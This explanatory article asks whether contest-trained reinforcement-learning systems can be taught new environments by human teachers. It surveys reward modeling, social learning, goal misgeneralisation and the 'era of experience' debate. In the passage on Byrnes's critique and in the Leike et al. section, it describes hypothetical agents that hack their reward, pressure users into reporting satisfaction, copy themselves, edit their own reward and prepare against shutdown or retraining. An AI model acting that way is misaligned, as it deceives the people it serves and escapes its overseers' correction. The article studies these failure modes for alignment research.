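# Can an AI Trained to Win Contests Be Taught New Environments by a Human Teacher?

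## What a contest-trained system, a teacher and a new environment are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for what it did, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers have used it to build programs that beat expert players at chess, Go and poker, and more recently to train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems. Such a system is contest-trained, meaning its skill comes mainly from reward for winning or for a correct final answer, and much less from copying people. Researchers disagree about whether a person can afterwards teach such a system to act well in a setting it never trained for, partly because "teach" and "new setting" can each mean several things.

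### Reward, return, policy and value

Suppose a driving program learned on a simulated race track. Ten times a second, it receives a camera image and the car's speed, and outputs a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does from what it observes. This policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. At the end of each race, or *episode*, the training software gives a *reward* of 1 if the car finished first and 0 otherwise. Later, the program's owners install it in a car on a public road, where it must stop at junctions and give way.

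A reward that arrives only at the finishing line gives no direct verdict on the second bend. Training therefore works with the *return*, the sum of all rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting alone favours reaching a reward sooner. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away.

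The *value function* gives the return to expect, on average, from a situation $s$ if the program goes on following its policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$$

Without a discount, the value of a position on the race track is the chance of winning from it. If the program starts the last lap in second place and wins three such races in ten, that position has a value of 0.3. Many training methods compare the results of an action with this estimate. If the program wins more often than that when it overtakes on the inside, the method adjusts the weights to make that move more probable in that position.

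After some millions of races, the network holds habits of action and, in many designs, estimates of value. It may also hold a model of how the world responds, such as how far the car slides when it brakes at a given speed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists the model as optional because many methods find good policies by trial and error without one. The reward rule normally stays in the training software. On a public road, the program is no longer rewarded for winning, but it still drives by the habits those rewards produced. Some of what it learned still applies, such as how tyres grip tarmac, but its estimate that being behind another car is bad is now a hazard.

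### Systems that learned by winning

The oldest successes are in board games, where programs can train by *self-play*, playing against copies of themselves so that their opponents improve as they do. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that must handle unfamiliar tasks, lists chess, Go and shogi among the games that reinforcement learning has mastered. It adds poker, the video game StarCraft and the negotiation game Diplomacy, where players cannot see everything that matters. Such hard problems typically take billions of interactions with the environment, so nearly all of this training happens in simulation. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) cites OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, which went through 180 years of simulated play per day.

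No human teacher can supply experience on that scale, so a minute of teaching has to help far more than a minute of ordinary practice. It sometimes can: Taylor and his colleagues had earlier used three minutes of human guidance to save a program seven hours of learning in simulated football. But they gave that guidance at the outset, to improve the program's start on reward training, so the result doesn't show whether a person can retrain a finished system.

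Language models are the newest members of the group. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For training purposes each token is an action, the text so far is the situation, and one complete answer is an episode. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training, describes the reward as coming from a program, for instance a unit test that runs the model's code or a check that its answer matches the known one exactly. There is no opponent in the usual sense. One widely used method nevertheless turns each problem into a contest among the model's own attempts. It collects a group of answers to the same problem and scores each answer by its distance from the group's average:

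$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

$R_k$ is the reward for answer $k$, $G$ is the number of answers, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Answers with above-average rewards become more probable, and those with below-average rewards become less probable.

Unlike the racing program, these models are trained on a very large amount of human writing before they receive any reward, so "contest-trained" describes only how they got better at solving problems, not everything they know.

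### New layout, new rules, new goal

A *new environment* is a setting whose layout, rules or goal differs from those in the system's training. This definition simplifies a division in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reviews how well reward-trained policies cope with unfamiliar settings without further training. The survey separates changes in the starting situation, in what the system observes, in how the world responds to its actions, and in the reward. In its driving example, a different town changes the situations, weather and light change the observations, the road surface changes the response, and a different destination changes the reward.

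For the racing program, an unfamiliar circuit is a new layout, and a familiar circuit at dusk is nearly one too. A wet track or a heavier car amounts to new rules, because the same brake pressure now has a different effect. Having to give way is a new goal.

In the first two cases the old reward still ranks the program's actions correctly. A car that brakes too late in the wet slides off and loses, so more practice under the same reward will cure the fault. The old reward ranks actions wrongly at a junction where another car has right of way. Suppose that in a race, pulling out in front of a rival led to victory six times in ten and holding back led to victory four times in ten. The racing reward then ranks pulling out higher, but on the road pulling out forces someone to brake or causes a crash, so the program should wait. More practice under the old reward would make the program pull out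 more reliably. Better estimates of value would not help, because the estimates already accurately predict victory in a race, which is the wrong goal on the road.

The camera picture may not show that anything has changed, since a gap in traffic looks much like a gap between racing cars. According to the survey, a single policy often needs some indication of which goal applies when the reward varies. Somebody has to supply that information from outside. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system in a new environment competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

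Most of the measurements concern the easier cases. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 varied the starting situation and 20 varied the reward, but none varied the reward alone. A typical example is Procgen, a set of arcade-style games from OpenAI, in which a program trains on 200 generated levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. Researchers often report the *generalisation gap*, the average return on the training levels minus that on the test levels. The survey warns that the size of this gap may mean little when the two rewards are not comparable, as with a racing program on a public road. These tests also involve no teacher, so they measure how much is left to teach but not whether teaching would succeed.

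### What a teacher can give

Suppose a driving instructor teaches the racing program by driving through the junction herself while a recorder stores the camera images and her actions. This is a *demonstration*, a teacher's own performance of the task for the learner to observe or copy. The simplest way to use a demonstration is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the teacher's action in each situation she met. Training usually reduces the penalty $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action $a$ in situation $s$. The penalty does not take into account the teacher's reason for the action. If the program gives braking at the junction a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9, and if the probability rises to 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1.

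She can also let the program drive and press the brake when it is about to pull out. This is a *correction*, a change to something the learner did or was about to do. Unlike in a demonstration, the program's own driving has produced the situation, which may be one that a careful driver would never have got into.

Or she can watch two recordings of the program at the junction and say which was better. This is *preference feedback*. A single judgement carries little information, but it takes less effort, and she can give it even if she could not perform the task herself. Engineers commonly use many such judgements to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good people would find a behaviour and then supplies the reward.

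Taylor and colleagues add advice in ordinary language and a graded series of exercises to the list. They suggest, as a question for research, that advice on actions may help most when the learner has many actions to choose from, and that feedback on results may help most when the teacher cannot make fast, detailed decisions. They also point out that many studies of "human" teaching, including some of their own, use a partly trained program in place of the human, because a program never tires and produces unlimited data. This is a weakness because nobody had established how closely these programs resemble people. In one earlier experiment with robots, people with no robotics background taught differently from roboticists, and the difference affected how well some algorithms worked.

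### Where a lesson can land

Teaching can change the network's weights. In *fine-tuning*, the owners continue training the network on the instructor's recordings. The network then uses the changed weights on every later drive, including when it returns to the race track.

Alternatively, the weights stay fixed and the lesson enters through what the program observes. Many policies carry an internal state, a running summary of the episode so far. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this state, which changes at every step, from the weights, which a learning algorithm adjusts more slowly. If the racing program has such a state, it might follow the instructor's car through several junctions, register that she waits at each one, and wait at the next. The state normally resets when the episode ends, so the lesson is lost. In a language model, the counterpart is the *context window*, the text that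 the model can take into account at once. An instruction or a worked example placed there can change the answers that follow without changing the weights.

This second route depends on the earlier training. A program that reacts only to the current camera picture cannot remember what the instructor did a minute ago. A program with a memory may still never have learned to use it to learn from an instructor's actions, because imitating a car that stopped gained it nothing on the race track. According to the survey of zero-shot generalisation, one practical reason to prefer fixed weights in high-stakes uses is that checking a network for safety is expensive, and each change to the weights may mean checking it again.

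### The order of training

Teaching an untrained network is a different job from teaching one that already wins races. When the teacher's examples come first, reward training starts from roughly human behaviour and modifies it. A network trained on reward first already has habits reinforced over millions of races, and the examples have to displace them.

Most language models learn from examples before they learn from reward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual sequence for models that reason at length as fine-tuning on example answers, then sometimes a round of preference training, then reward for answers that a program can check. One reason for this order is that, under group scoring, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, because all the rewards are 0 and no answer stands above the average. Training on examples first improves the model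 enough that some attempts succeed. In a comparison on school mathematics, *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) found that a model trained by reward alone improved eventually, but only after extensive exploration. Starting from examples helped most early on, and the benefit shrank as training continued. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics* reports a similar pattern in the dungeon game NetHack, where an agent that first learned from recordings of ordinary human players then learned many times faster from reward and reached a level that reward alone had not produced.

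None of these results tests teaching after reward training. Some current recipes come closer because they end with training on human preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe in eight stages, starts with 9 million example conversations, continues with reward training in reasoning, coding and following instructions, adds three stages of tool use, and ends with preference training for qualities that no program can check. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) also puts mathematics, puzzles and code before preference rewards. But both models were first trained on examples, so the late teaching refines behavior that those examples had already shaped.

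*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders directly. The study trained one mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in several ways and measured each version's average accuracy over five sets of competition-level problems.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 34.0 |
| Examples only | 47.3 |
| Reward only | 49.4 |
| Examples, then reward | 52.5 |
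| Reward, then examples | 37.4 |
| Reward, then examples, with a limit on how far the policy could shift | 38.3 |

The same examples raised the untrained model's score by 13 points and lowered the reward-trained model's by 12. Limiting the shift recovered less than one point. Fu and colleagues conclude that reward training had reduced the model's *plasticity*, its capacity to go on learning. The experiment does test demonstrations after reward training, and the result is discouraging, but it covers a single model of modest size, and the example answers came from other language models, not from people. The examples also dealt with the same kind of mathematics the model had already practised, so the experiment measured their effect on an existing skill, not whether the model could learn a new environment.

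## Four answers to the question

Reward training may have caused the loss of accuracy that Fu and colleagues measured by leaving the network less able to learn, for example, or copying finished answers may have been the wrong way to teach it. Such explanations rest on four broader views of what reward training leaves in a system and what a person can still add. The people who hold these views were mostly addressing other questions, so each view has to be extended somewhat to cover a system that a human teaches after it has been trained to win contests.

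### Skill first, purpose afterwards

In the most optimistic view, the real world is one more game. The racing program can already handle a car. On a public road, people score its driving by judgement, without a written rule, so it still has to learn what they count as driving well.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest argument for dividing the work this way. Games come with a score, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not, so the paper splits the problem into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. A person's feedback trains a reward model, which supplies the agent's reward. The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so the person keeps judging whatever the agent has most recently learned to do.

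The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and machine learning has done well with other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture a picture of a cat. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this with a standard problem in computer science, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods the search can take exponential time, but a proposed route can be checked quickly. They admit exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. If the user also asks for an explanation, judging is again easier than answering.

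They also argue that a suitable reward always exists in principle. Let a history $h$ be the full record of what the agent observed and did, and let $H$ be the set of histories that the user would accept. If $H$ is not empty, the reward could simply be

$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and an agent that maximised it would behave acceptably. This is a modest result, since it leaves open whether a network can represent such a reward, whether it can learn it from an affordable number of judgements, and whether training will find the policy that maximises it.

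This method appeals to a teacher because she judges only the outcome. If the program causes a near miss, reinforcement learning works out which of the previous fifty steering movements was at fault, so she does not have to. To teach by demonstration, she has to know roughly the best way to act, and even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it copies. When the outcome is too hard to judge, Leike and colleagues propose training assistants on simpler tasks first. A person judging a novel, for instance, could have one system summarise the plot and another check the grammar.

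The programme does not begin with a finished champion. Its agent learns from the reward model throughout, and the plan to plug in more capable agents as they appear could mean better learning methods as easily as agents with a past. To reach a contest-trained system, the argument needs an extra premise, which comes first here:

1. Skill gained in contests survives a change of reward and can serve the new one.
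2. People can judge results in the new environment, including results they could not produce.
3. A reward model can learn those judgements well enough to train an able agent.

If all three hold, people can teach the system by replacing its reward. Leike and colleagues offer some support for the added premise. They suggest that alignment, meaning getting an agent to act on its user's intentions, might be easier for agents already effective at broad real-world tasks. Such agents may have had to learn about cooperation, fairness and what other people believe, so a teacher could refer to those concepts instead of teaching them from scratch. This applies better to a language model than to a racing program, which has had little need to learn about fairness.

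In a related proposal, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each reward the person might have and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. She therefore has a reason to teach it through her actions, for example by stopping early and obviously at a junction so that the machine sees why. Leike and colleagues object that designers must now specify the starting probabilities, which may be as hard as specifying the reward. They also doubt that the person knows her reward, because people are often unaware of many of their own preferences.

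They also acknowledge weaknesses in their programme. A capable agent may find behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people would reject. They describe this problem, called *reward hacking*, as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Even with a correct reward, an agent may explore too little or stop improving too early, and end up behaving as if it were pursuing a different reward.

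### Learning from a teacher as a skill of its own

Replacing the reward requires more training. An instructor who just drives ahead of the program and expects it to take notice is relying instead on *social learning*, which is improvement through observing others in the same environment. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) argue in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that reward training does not normally produce this ability.

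Their reasoning starts with a learner that must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and that receives a reward only at the goal. An expert in the same room opens the door in plain view. A common family of training methods changes the learner's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

where $J$ is the return that training tries to raise and $R_t$ is the return that follows step $t$. If the learner never reaches the goal in that episode, every $R_t$ is 0 and so is the whole sum. The weights stay as they were, although the learner has just watched somebody solve the hardest part of the task. The expert's own reward does not help, because it goes to the expert.

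A system that already wins its contests does collect rewards, so this derivation doesn't cover it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), gives an argument that comes closer to covering it. Reward can teach a learner to attend to an expert only in situations where the expert's behaviour provides useful information. Suppose the learner already observes everything that determines its reward, the expert's behaviour does not affect that reward, and the learner keeps a separate value for every situation. Then the expert's behaviour makes no difference to any value, so training does not reinforce attending to it. The proof covers only this idealised learner, but it suggests why a racing program with a clear view of the track might never learn to use another driver as a source of information.

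The argument also suggests how reward training may produce a habit of copying. If training includes knowledgeable companions and penalizes finding things out alone, copying them can raise the learner's reward. Ndousse and colleagues add a task of predicting what the learner will observe next, so that a surprising action by the expert changes the network even when no reward follows. The DeepMind team hides some of the information the learner needs and removes the expert partway through, so that the learner has to remember. The team calls the resulting ability a "cognitive gadget", a term from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes for a mental skill that people acquire through experience.

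A person can then teach the finished system without changing its weights. Ndousse and colleagues contrast teaching someone to fish with teaching them to learn from others, which would also let them pick up hunting and swimming. A person can therefore teach a contest-trained system by example if its contests rewarded learning from others. Otherwise, the teacher should expect the system to mostly ignore the demonstrations.

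In both projects, the learner and the expert earn reward under the same rule, so the learner has to discover how to succeed but never has to work out that the expert wants something different. The argument therefore applies more directly to a new layout or a hidden rule than to a new goal. For example, an instructor who gives way at a junction is pursuing a goal that the AI was never rewarded for in racing.

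### Early goals outlast later training

A learner that follows others may also have learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the DeepMind team's agent with a partner that acted wrongly, and the agent kept following it despite losing reward. Training had rewarded only correct performance, but the agent's companions had always been competent, so following them had always meant performing correctly.

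Shah and colleagues explain this by noting that when a network learns from examples, two settings of its weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well on everything in training but behave differently elsewhere. The training score doesn't distinguish between them, so which one the network ends up with depends on its built-in tendencies and on chance, including its random starting weights. Training with a correct reward therefore does not guarantee that the network learns the intended goal.

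A teacher's lessons leave the same kind of gap. Suppose the instructor corrects the racing program at forty junctions until it waits at every one. It may have learned to give way to others, or it may equally have learned to avoid collisions that would end its race. Either policy would make it wait at all forty junctions, but under the second it will still pull out elsewhere whenever it calculates that the other driver will brake in time.

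*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) adds that the system's history affects which policy it ends up with. Agents trained in simple mazes on one goal and then another kept some of the preferences they had learned from the first. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger and impeded the learning of whatever was new in the second goal. Brown and Young connect this with *gradient starvation*, in which a feature that already explains the training signal leaves little error from which to learn others. If the racing program already brakes for obstacles, and obstacles explain most of the instructor's braking, her recordings leave little error from which it can learn about right of way.

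The argument for this view is that any finite set of lessons is ambiguous and the network is biased towards what it already values. Teaching can therefore correct the behaviour in the cases taught while the old goal still governs others, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. The evidence is indirect, because both stages in Brown and Young's work used reward and neither involved a human teacher.

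Shah and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs only if the system is capable of the intended task, and they call a system capable if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. A system that needed to learn the task from scratch would count as incompetent in the new environment. They do not claim that a system that misgeneralises is unteachable, and their definition even implies that some quick lesson would work in that environment, though it implies nothing about the next one.

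### Practice teaches more than people can

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, doubt that the human teacher should have such a large role. They argue that agents will soon learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. In their view, imitating people can make a system competent in many fields but probably can't take it beyond human ability. New theorems and technologies are by definition missing from human data, and the supply of high-quality human data is running out. An agent that practices generates new data, which improve as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a formal mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more.

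They extend the criticism to human judgement. An expert who approves or rejects a proposed action before seeing its effects can reward only ideas she already recognises as good, which limits the agent's performance. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from what happened in the environment, such as exam results or the measured strength of a new material. People can also give grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, but a chef's approval of the recipe in advance is not grounded.

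Silver and Sutton do not expect an AI trained to win games to adapt to new environments unaided. They say earlier systems mastered simulations with one precisely defined reward but did not advance to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They propose letting the agent keep learning in the new environment for months or years, with rewards drawn from that environment. People would still have to say which of the many measurable quantities matter.

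For this they propose letting users adjust the reward. A network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and puts out a single number. A user who wants to get fitter might cause it to combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and her later reports of satisfaction would change the combination. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $x_i$, and the scheme is

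$$r_\phi = \sum_i \phi_i x_i, \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\phi(s_t)\right], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \, U(\pi_\phi)$$

The agent practises until its policy $\pi_\phi$ earns as much reward as possible under the current weighting $\phi$. The user's feedback $U$ on its behaviour is then used to choose a better weighting, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of practice. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their feedback could change its reward before it used up the world's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with how people revise the targets they set for one another, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

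Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is stricter than the AlphaProof example, since its investor Sequoia Capital describes an approach with no human data in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way but rejects the proposal for controlling it. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness could get more reward by forcing her to exercise, and one rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If her satisfaction is added to the reward, the agent has a reason to pressure her into saying she is satisfied. Byrnes interprets the two-level scheme as a search through a space of possible rewards, perhaps one with a hundred adjustable weights. A better search method does not help if every reward in that space would make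 a sufficiently capable agent behave dangerously.

He also doubts that users could correct mistakes as they appeared. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by learned estimates of value, and the true reward can revise those estimates only after the agent acts. That is too late if the plan is, for example, to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward. An agent that plans well enough would also foresee that people might switch it off or retrain it, and would prepare for that as for any other obstacle.

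Byrnes's objection depends on how capable the agent is. He accepts that training a system, watching it and adjusting the reward works well today and will keep working for a while. He also largely exempts current language models, because they get most of their behaviour from human text. He objects to the expectation that the same procedure will remain safe as agents improve, which leaves room for teaching a present-day racing program to give way. He argues from how such agents learn and plan, and he supports his central premise, that every available reward is dangerous, with examples and a challenge to propose a better one. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, though nobody has found it yet.

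### Which answers can be true together

Silver and Sutton are closer to Leike and colleagues than their rhetoric suggests. Both want agents to learn how to do a task through reinforcement learning, with people influencing what counts as success. Silver and Sutton's complaint about judging actions in advance does not apply to a teacher who judges outcomes, as Leike and colleagues recommend. The remaining difference is the signal that the agent practises on, which is a prediction of human approval for Leike and colleagues and a set of measured quantities for Silver and Sutton. Byrnes's objection applies to both, and Leike and colleagues had already named reward hacking as their chief worry.

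The claim that an AI needs separate training to learn from a teacher is also compatible with a preference for learning by practice. The DeepMind team used no human recordings in training and relied on the agent's own reward, so the agent learned to make use of people through practice. The claim conflicts with the skill-first view only if someone believes that winning alone makes a system attentive to teachers, and Leike and colleagues do not believe this.

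The sharpest conflict is between reusing a skill and dropping the goal it was trained for. Leike and colleagues put the goal in one network, the reward model, and the skill in another, the policy. A finished contest-trained system doesn't include its old reward function, but its skill and its old goal may still be hard to separate. In a racing system, for example, good cornering and a tendency to avoid staying behind another car may depend on many of the same weights. If engineers can change that tendency without losing the cornering, a new reward will redirect the system with little extra training; otherwise, the old goal will remain along with the skill. The system might also learn quickly in the cases people teach but return to its old behavior in the ones they leave out.

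The table lists each view's answers to the questions in the next seven sections. No view addresses all seven, so many entries are inferences from the view's premises. A dash means that the premises imply no definite answer.

| Question | Skill first, purpose afterwards | Learning from a teacher is a separate skill | Early goals persist | Practice teaches more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by watching a teacher | Possible, but judging outcomes is the better channel | Only if training made watching pay | The system may adopt following as its goal | Useful as one kind of experience |
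| Reach of demonstrations and corrections | Shorter than that of a learned reward | Short for copied actions, longer for a habit of learning from others | Good on similar cases, with old habits elsewhere | Limited by the teacher's own ability |
| A new reward from human preferences | Works if feedback continues during training | — | Works in part, against resistance from old values | Works best when people report consequences |
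| Trainability and forgetting | Old skill survives and adapts quickly | Little at stake, since weights can stay fixed | Old values survive and slow the learning of new ones | Learning can continue indefinitely |
| Goal after teaching | The one in the reward model, if training succeeds | The teacher's, where both share a reward | A mixture that depends on the order of training | The one set by the current reward, open to revision |
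| Instruction and feedback alone | Enough to convey the purpose | Enough only if training rewarded their use | — | Enough to choose a reward, with practice doing the rest |
| Need for a human teacher | Needed to define success, not to show the method | Greatest where finding out alone is costly | Practice alone does not ensure the right goal | Small, mainly to adjust the reward |

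## Can a reward-trained agent learn by watching a teacher?

The simplest way to teach is to do the task where the learner can see it. The driving instructor takes her own car through the junction and the racing program follows, so nobody has to collect recordings or retrain a network. But because the program's weights stay fixed, it must already have learned to use what other drivers do. Researchers have trained simulated agents to do this by changing the reward training in several specific ways. Ordinary reward training mostly fails to produce this ability, for reasons that can be explained with a little mathematics.

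### Why reward alone gives no reason to watch

An agent that sees an expert open a locked door, but never reaches the goal itself, gets a policy-gradient update of exactly zero. A small calculation shows where the demonstration drops out. Suppose the agent steps forward in a certain position with probability 0.3, and a single adjustable number controls that probability. Under the softmax, the standard formula for converting such numbers into probabilities, the slope of $\log \pi$ with respect to this number is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. If the agent steps forward, training multiplies the slope by the return $R$ that followed and by a small step size, here 0.1:

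$$\text{change} = 0.1 \times 0.7 \times R$$

If the agent reaches the goal and $R = 1$, the number rises by 0.07 and the agent becomes slightly more likely to step forward next time. If $R = 0$, nothing changes, however instructive the episode was. The full update has one such term for each of the agent's actions and none for the expert's. As Ndousse and colleagues point out, the learner has no access to the expert's observations or actions, so for the learner the expert is part of how the environment behaves.

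Many methods replace the return with the difference between the return and an estimate of value. This can cause some change early on, while the estimates are still random. After enough episodes without reward, both the estimates and the difference settle at zero.

*Q-learning*, another common family of methods, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and a second one, made a moment later when the agent has reached situation $s'$:

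$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2$$

Suppose a network's random starting weights give the current action a value of −0.03 and the best action in the next situation a value of 0.08. With no reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted next value exceeds the current one by about 0.11. The network adjusts to reduce this difference and learns a little about which situations lead to which. Ndousse and colleagues show that this benefit soon fades. As unrewarded episodes accumulate, every estimate shrinks towards zero. If an expert then opens the door, the only correction left is setting the value of the open door to zero as well, which the network can do without representing what lies beyond it.

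Both arguments apply to an agent that has not scored yet. A racing champion scores all the time, so the proof in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, about a learner that sees everything relevant and keeps a table of values, matters more in its case. With $x$ for the features of the environment and $e$ for the behaviour of an expert who does not affect the reward, the proof amounts to

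$$Q\big((x,e),a\big) = Q(x,a) \quad \text{for every } e$$

The best action is therefore the same whatever the expert does. In a race, other cars do affect the reward because they can block the program, so it has an incentive to treat them as obstacles but not to learn from them.

The proof doesn't hold if something is hidden from the program. If there is oil on the road beyond the crest of a hill, another driver's swerve is evidence of it, and a program that reacts to the swerve will win more often. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, which share weights between situations instead of keeping a separate entry for each. Networks might therefore learn to watch, but sharing weights gives them no incentive to do so.

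### Making trial and error expensive

Ndousse and colleagues built a game, Goal Cycle, in which knowing the hidden order of three identical goal tiles helps an agent score. The agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid and sees only the 7-by-7 area near it. It earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and 1 for each further tile it reaches in the correct order. It loses 1.5 points for each tile it reaches out of order. The correct order changes from episode to episode.

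With three tiles there are only two possible orders, so an agent standing on its first tile has an even chance of guessing the next one. The guess is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1.5) = -0.25$$

on average, while following an expert who knows the order is worth 1. A careful agent can recover the loss on later laps, because one guess is enough to reveal the order, but it has to discover that strategy first. An agent that often makes mistakes does better to stop after the first tile.

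The researchers trained most of the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, and gave each network a memory of the episode. Agents that trained alone all settled at a return of 1. So did every PPO agent that trained alongside two experts, although the experts were going round the tiles in the right order nearby. To make the experts easier to pick out, the game changed an agent's colour from red to blue as it collected rewards. To produce the experts, the researchers had to start training with a small penalty and raise it in steps.

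Watching began to pay once the researchers added a second training task, in which the network predicts its own next view. The penalty for a poor prediction is the average error

$$J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \right|$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted view. An expert's surprising move therefore changes the weights even without reward. To predict well the network has to anticipate the expert's movements, since they are part of the next view. Nothing in this task makes the agent copy the expert. But once the network represents what the expert is doing, reward has something to work with, and an agent that happens to follow the expert round the tiles gets the points.

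Most runs with this addition ended with higher scores than the experts, but others failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed once the order was clear. When the experts were less skilled, the learners still did better than agents trained alone, but only one run in five outscored its experts.

A further experiment more closely resembles a human teaching a finished system. The researchers took agents trained on three tiles, stopped their training and put them into unfamiliar environments with new experts. One environment had four tiles, which allow six orders. The other two, called Four Rooms and Maze, were larger grids where walls hid a single goal. The agents that had learned to watch used the new experts' movements to find their way, and easily beat agents trained alone. They also beat agents that had learned by behavioural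 cloning from the three-tile experts, even though the cloned agents had the advantage of training on the experts' actual observations and actions. The cloned agents did worse than the original experts in all three environments. Even the original experts did badly with four tiles, where they kept visiting tiles in the wrong order and ended with large negative scores.

The study does test teaching after reward training, since the lesson came from a new expert and the weights no longer changed. But both the learners and the experts were programs, and the learners had practised with experts from the beginning. The only agents trained alone and then given a teacher were a comparison group, and they failed in the new environments. They had never properly learned the original task either, so their failure doesn't show how an agent that had learned to win alone would do.

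The penalty was essential. Without it, a blind guess at the second tile is worth half a point on average, and agents trained this way didn't come to rely on experts. With four tiles, they performed about as well as the original experts. Ndousse and colleagues compare this with animals, which learn from others mainly when exploring alone takes a lot of effort or is dangerous.

With the penalty in place, some agents relied on experts too much. One learned to solve the three-tile game alone, but after about 500,000 episodes with an expert always present, it had stopped exploring when there was no expert. The researchers resumed training from that point with no expert in three-quarters of the episodes. The agent then remained able to solve the game alone and still used experts when it met them. It also did better alone than agents that had always trained alone, because training with experts had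 led it to a strategy that those agents never found.

### Remembering the lesson

An instructor who drives ahead of the program to teach it to wait at junctions needs it to keep waiting at them after she has left. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) set out to train an agent that would keep using a demonstration after the demonstrator had gone. Their paper, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, is the published account of DeepMind's project.

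The researchers moved the game into a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground and obstacles, and used coloured spheres as goals. Going round the circuit in either direction counts as correct, so a random order of $n$ spheres is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The agent loses a point for each wrong sphere. During training, the expert was a hand-written program that knew the correct order.

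To measure what passes from expert to agent, the team compared the agent's scores in three conditions. Let $E$ be the expert's score, $A_{\text{full}}$ the agent's score with the expert present throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ its score when the expert disappears halfway, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ its score alone. The *cultural transmission metric* is

$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

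Suppose the expert scores 10. An agent that follows perfectly but can't score without the expert gets 10 if the expert stays throughout, 5 if the expert leaves halfway and 0 if it is alone from the start, so the metric is $(10 + 5 - 0)/20 = 0.75$. If the agent continues perfectly after the expert leaves, it scores 10 instead of 5 in the second case, and the metric is 1.

| Agent (expert scores 10) | Expert present throughout | Expert leaves halfway | Alone | Metric |
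|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, then forgets | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
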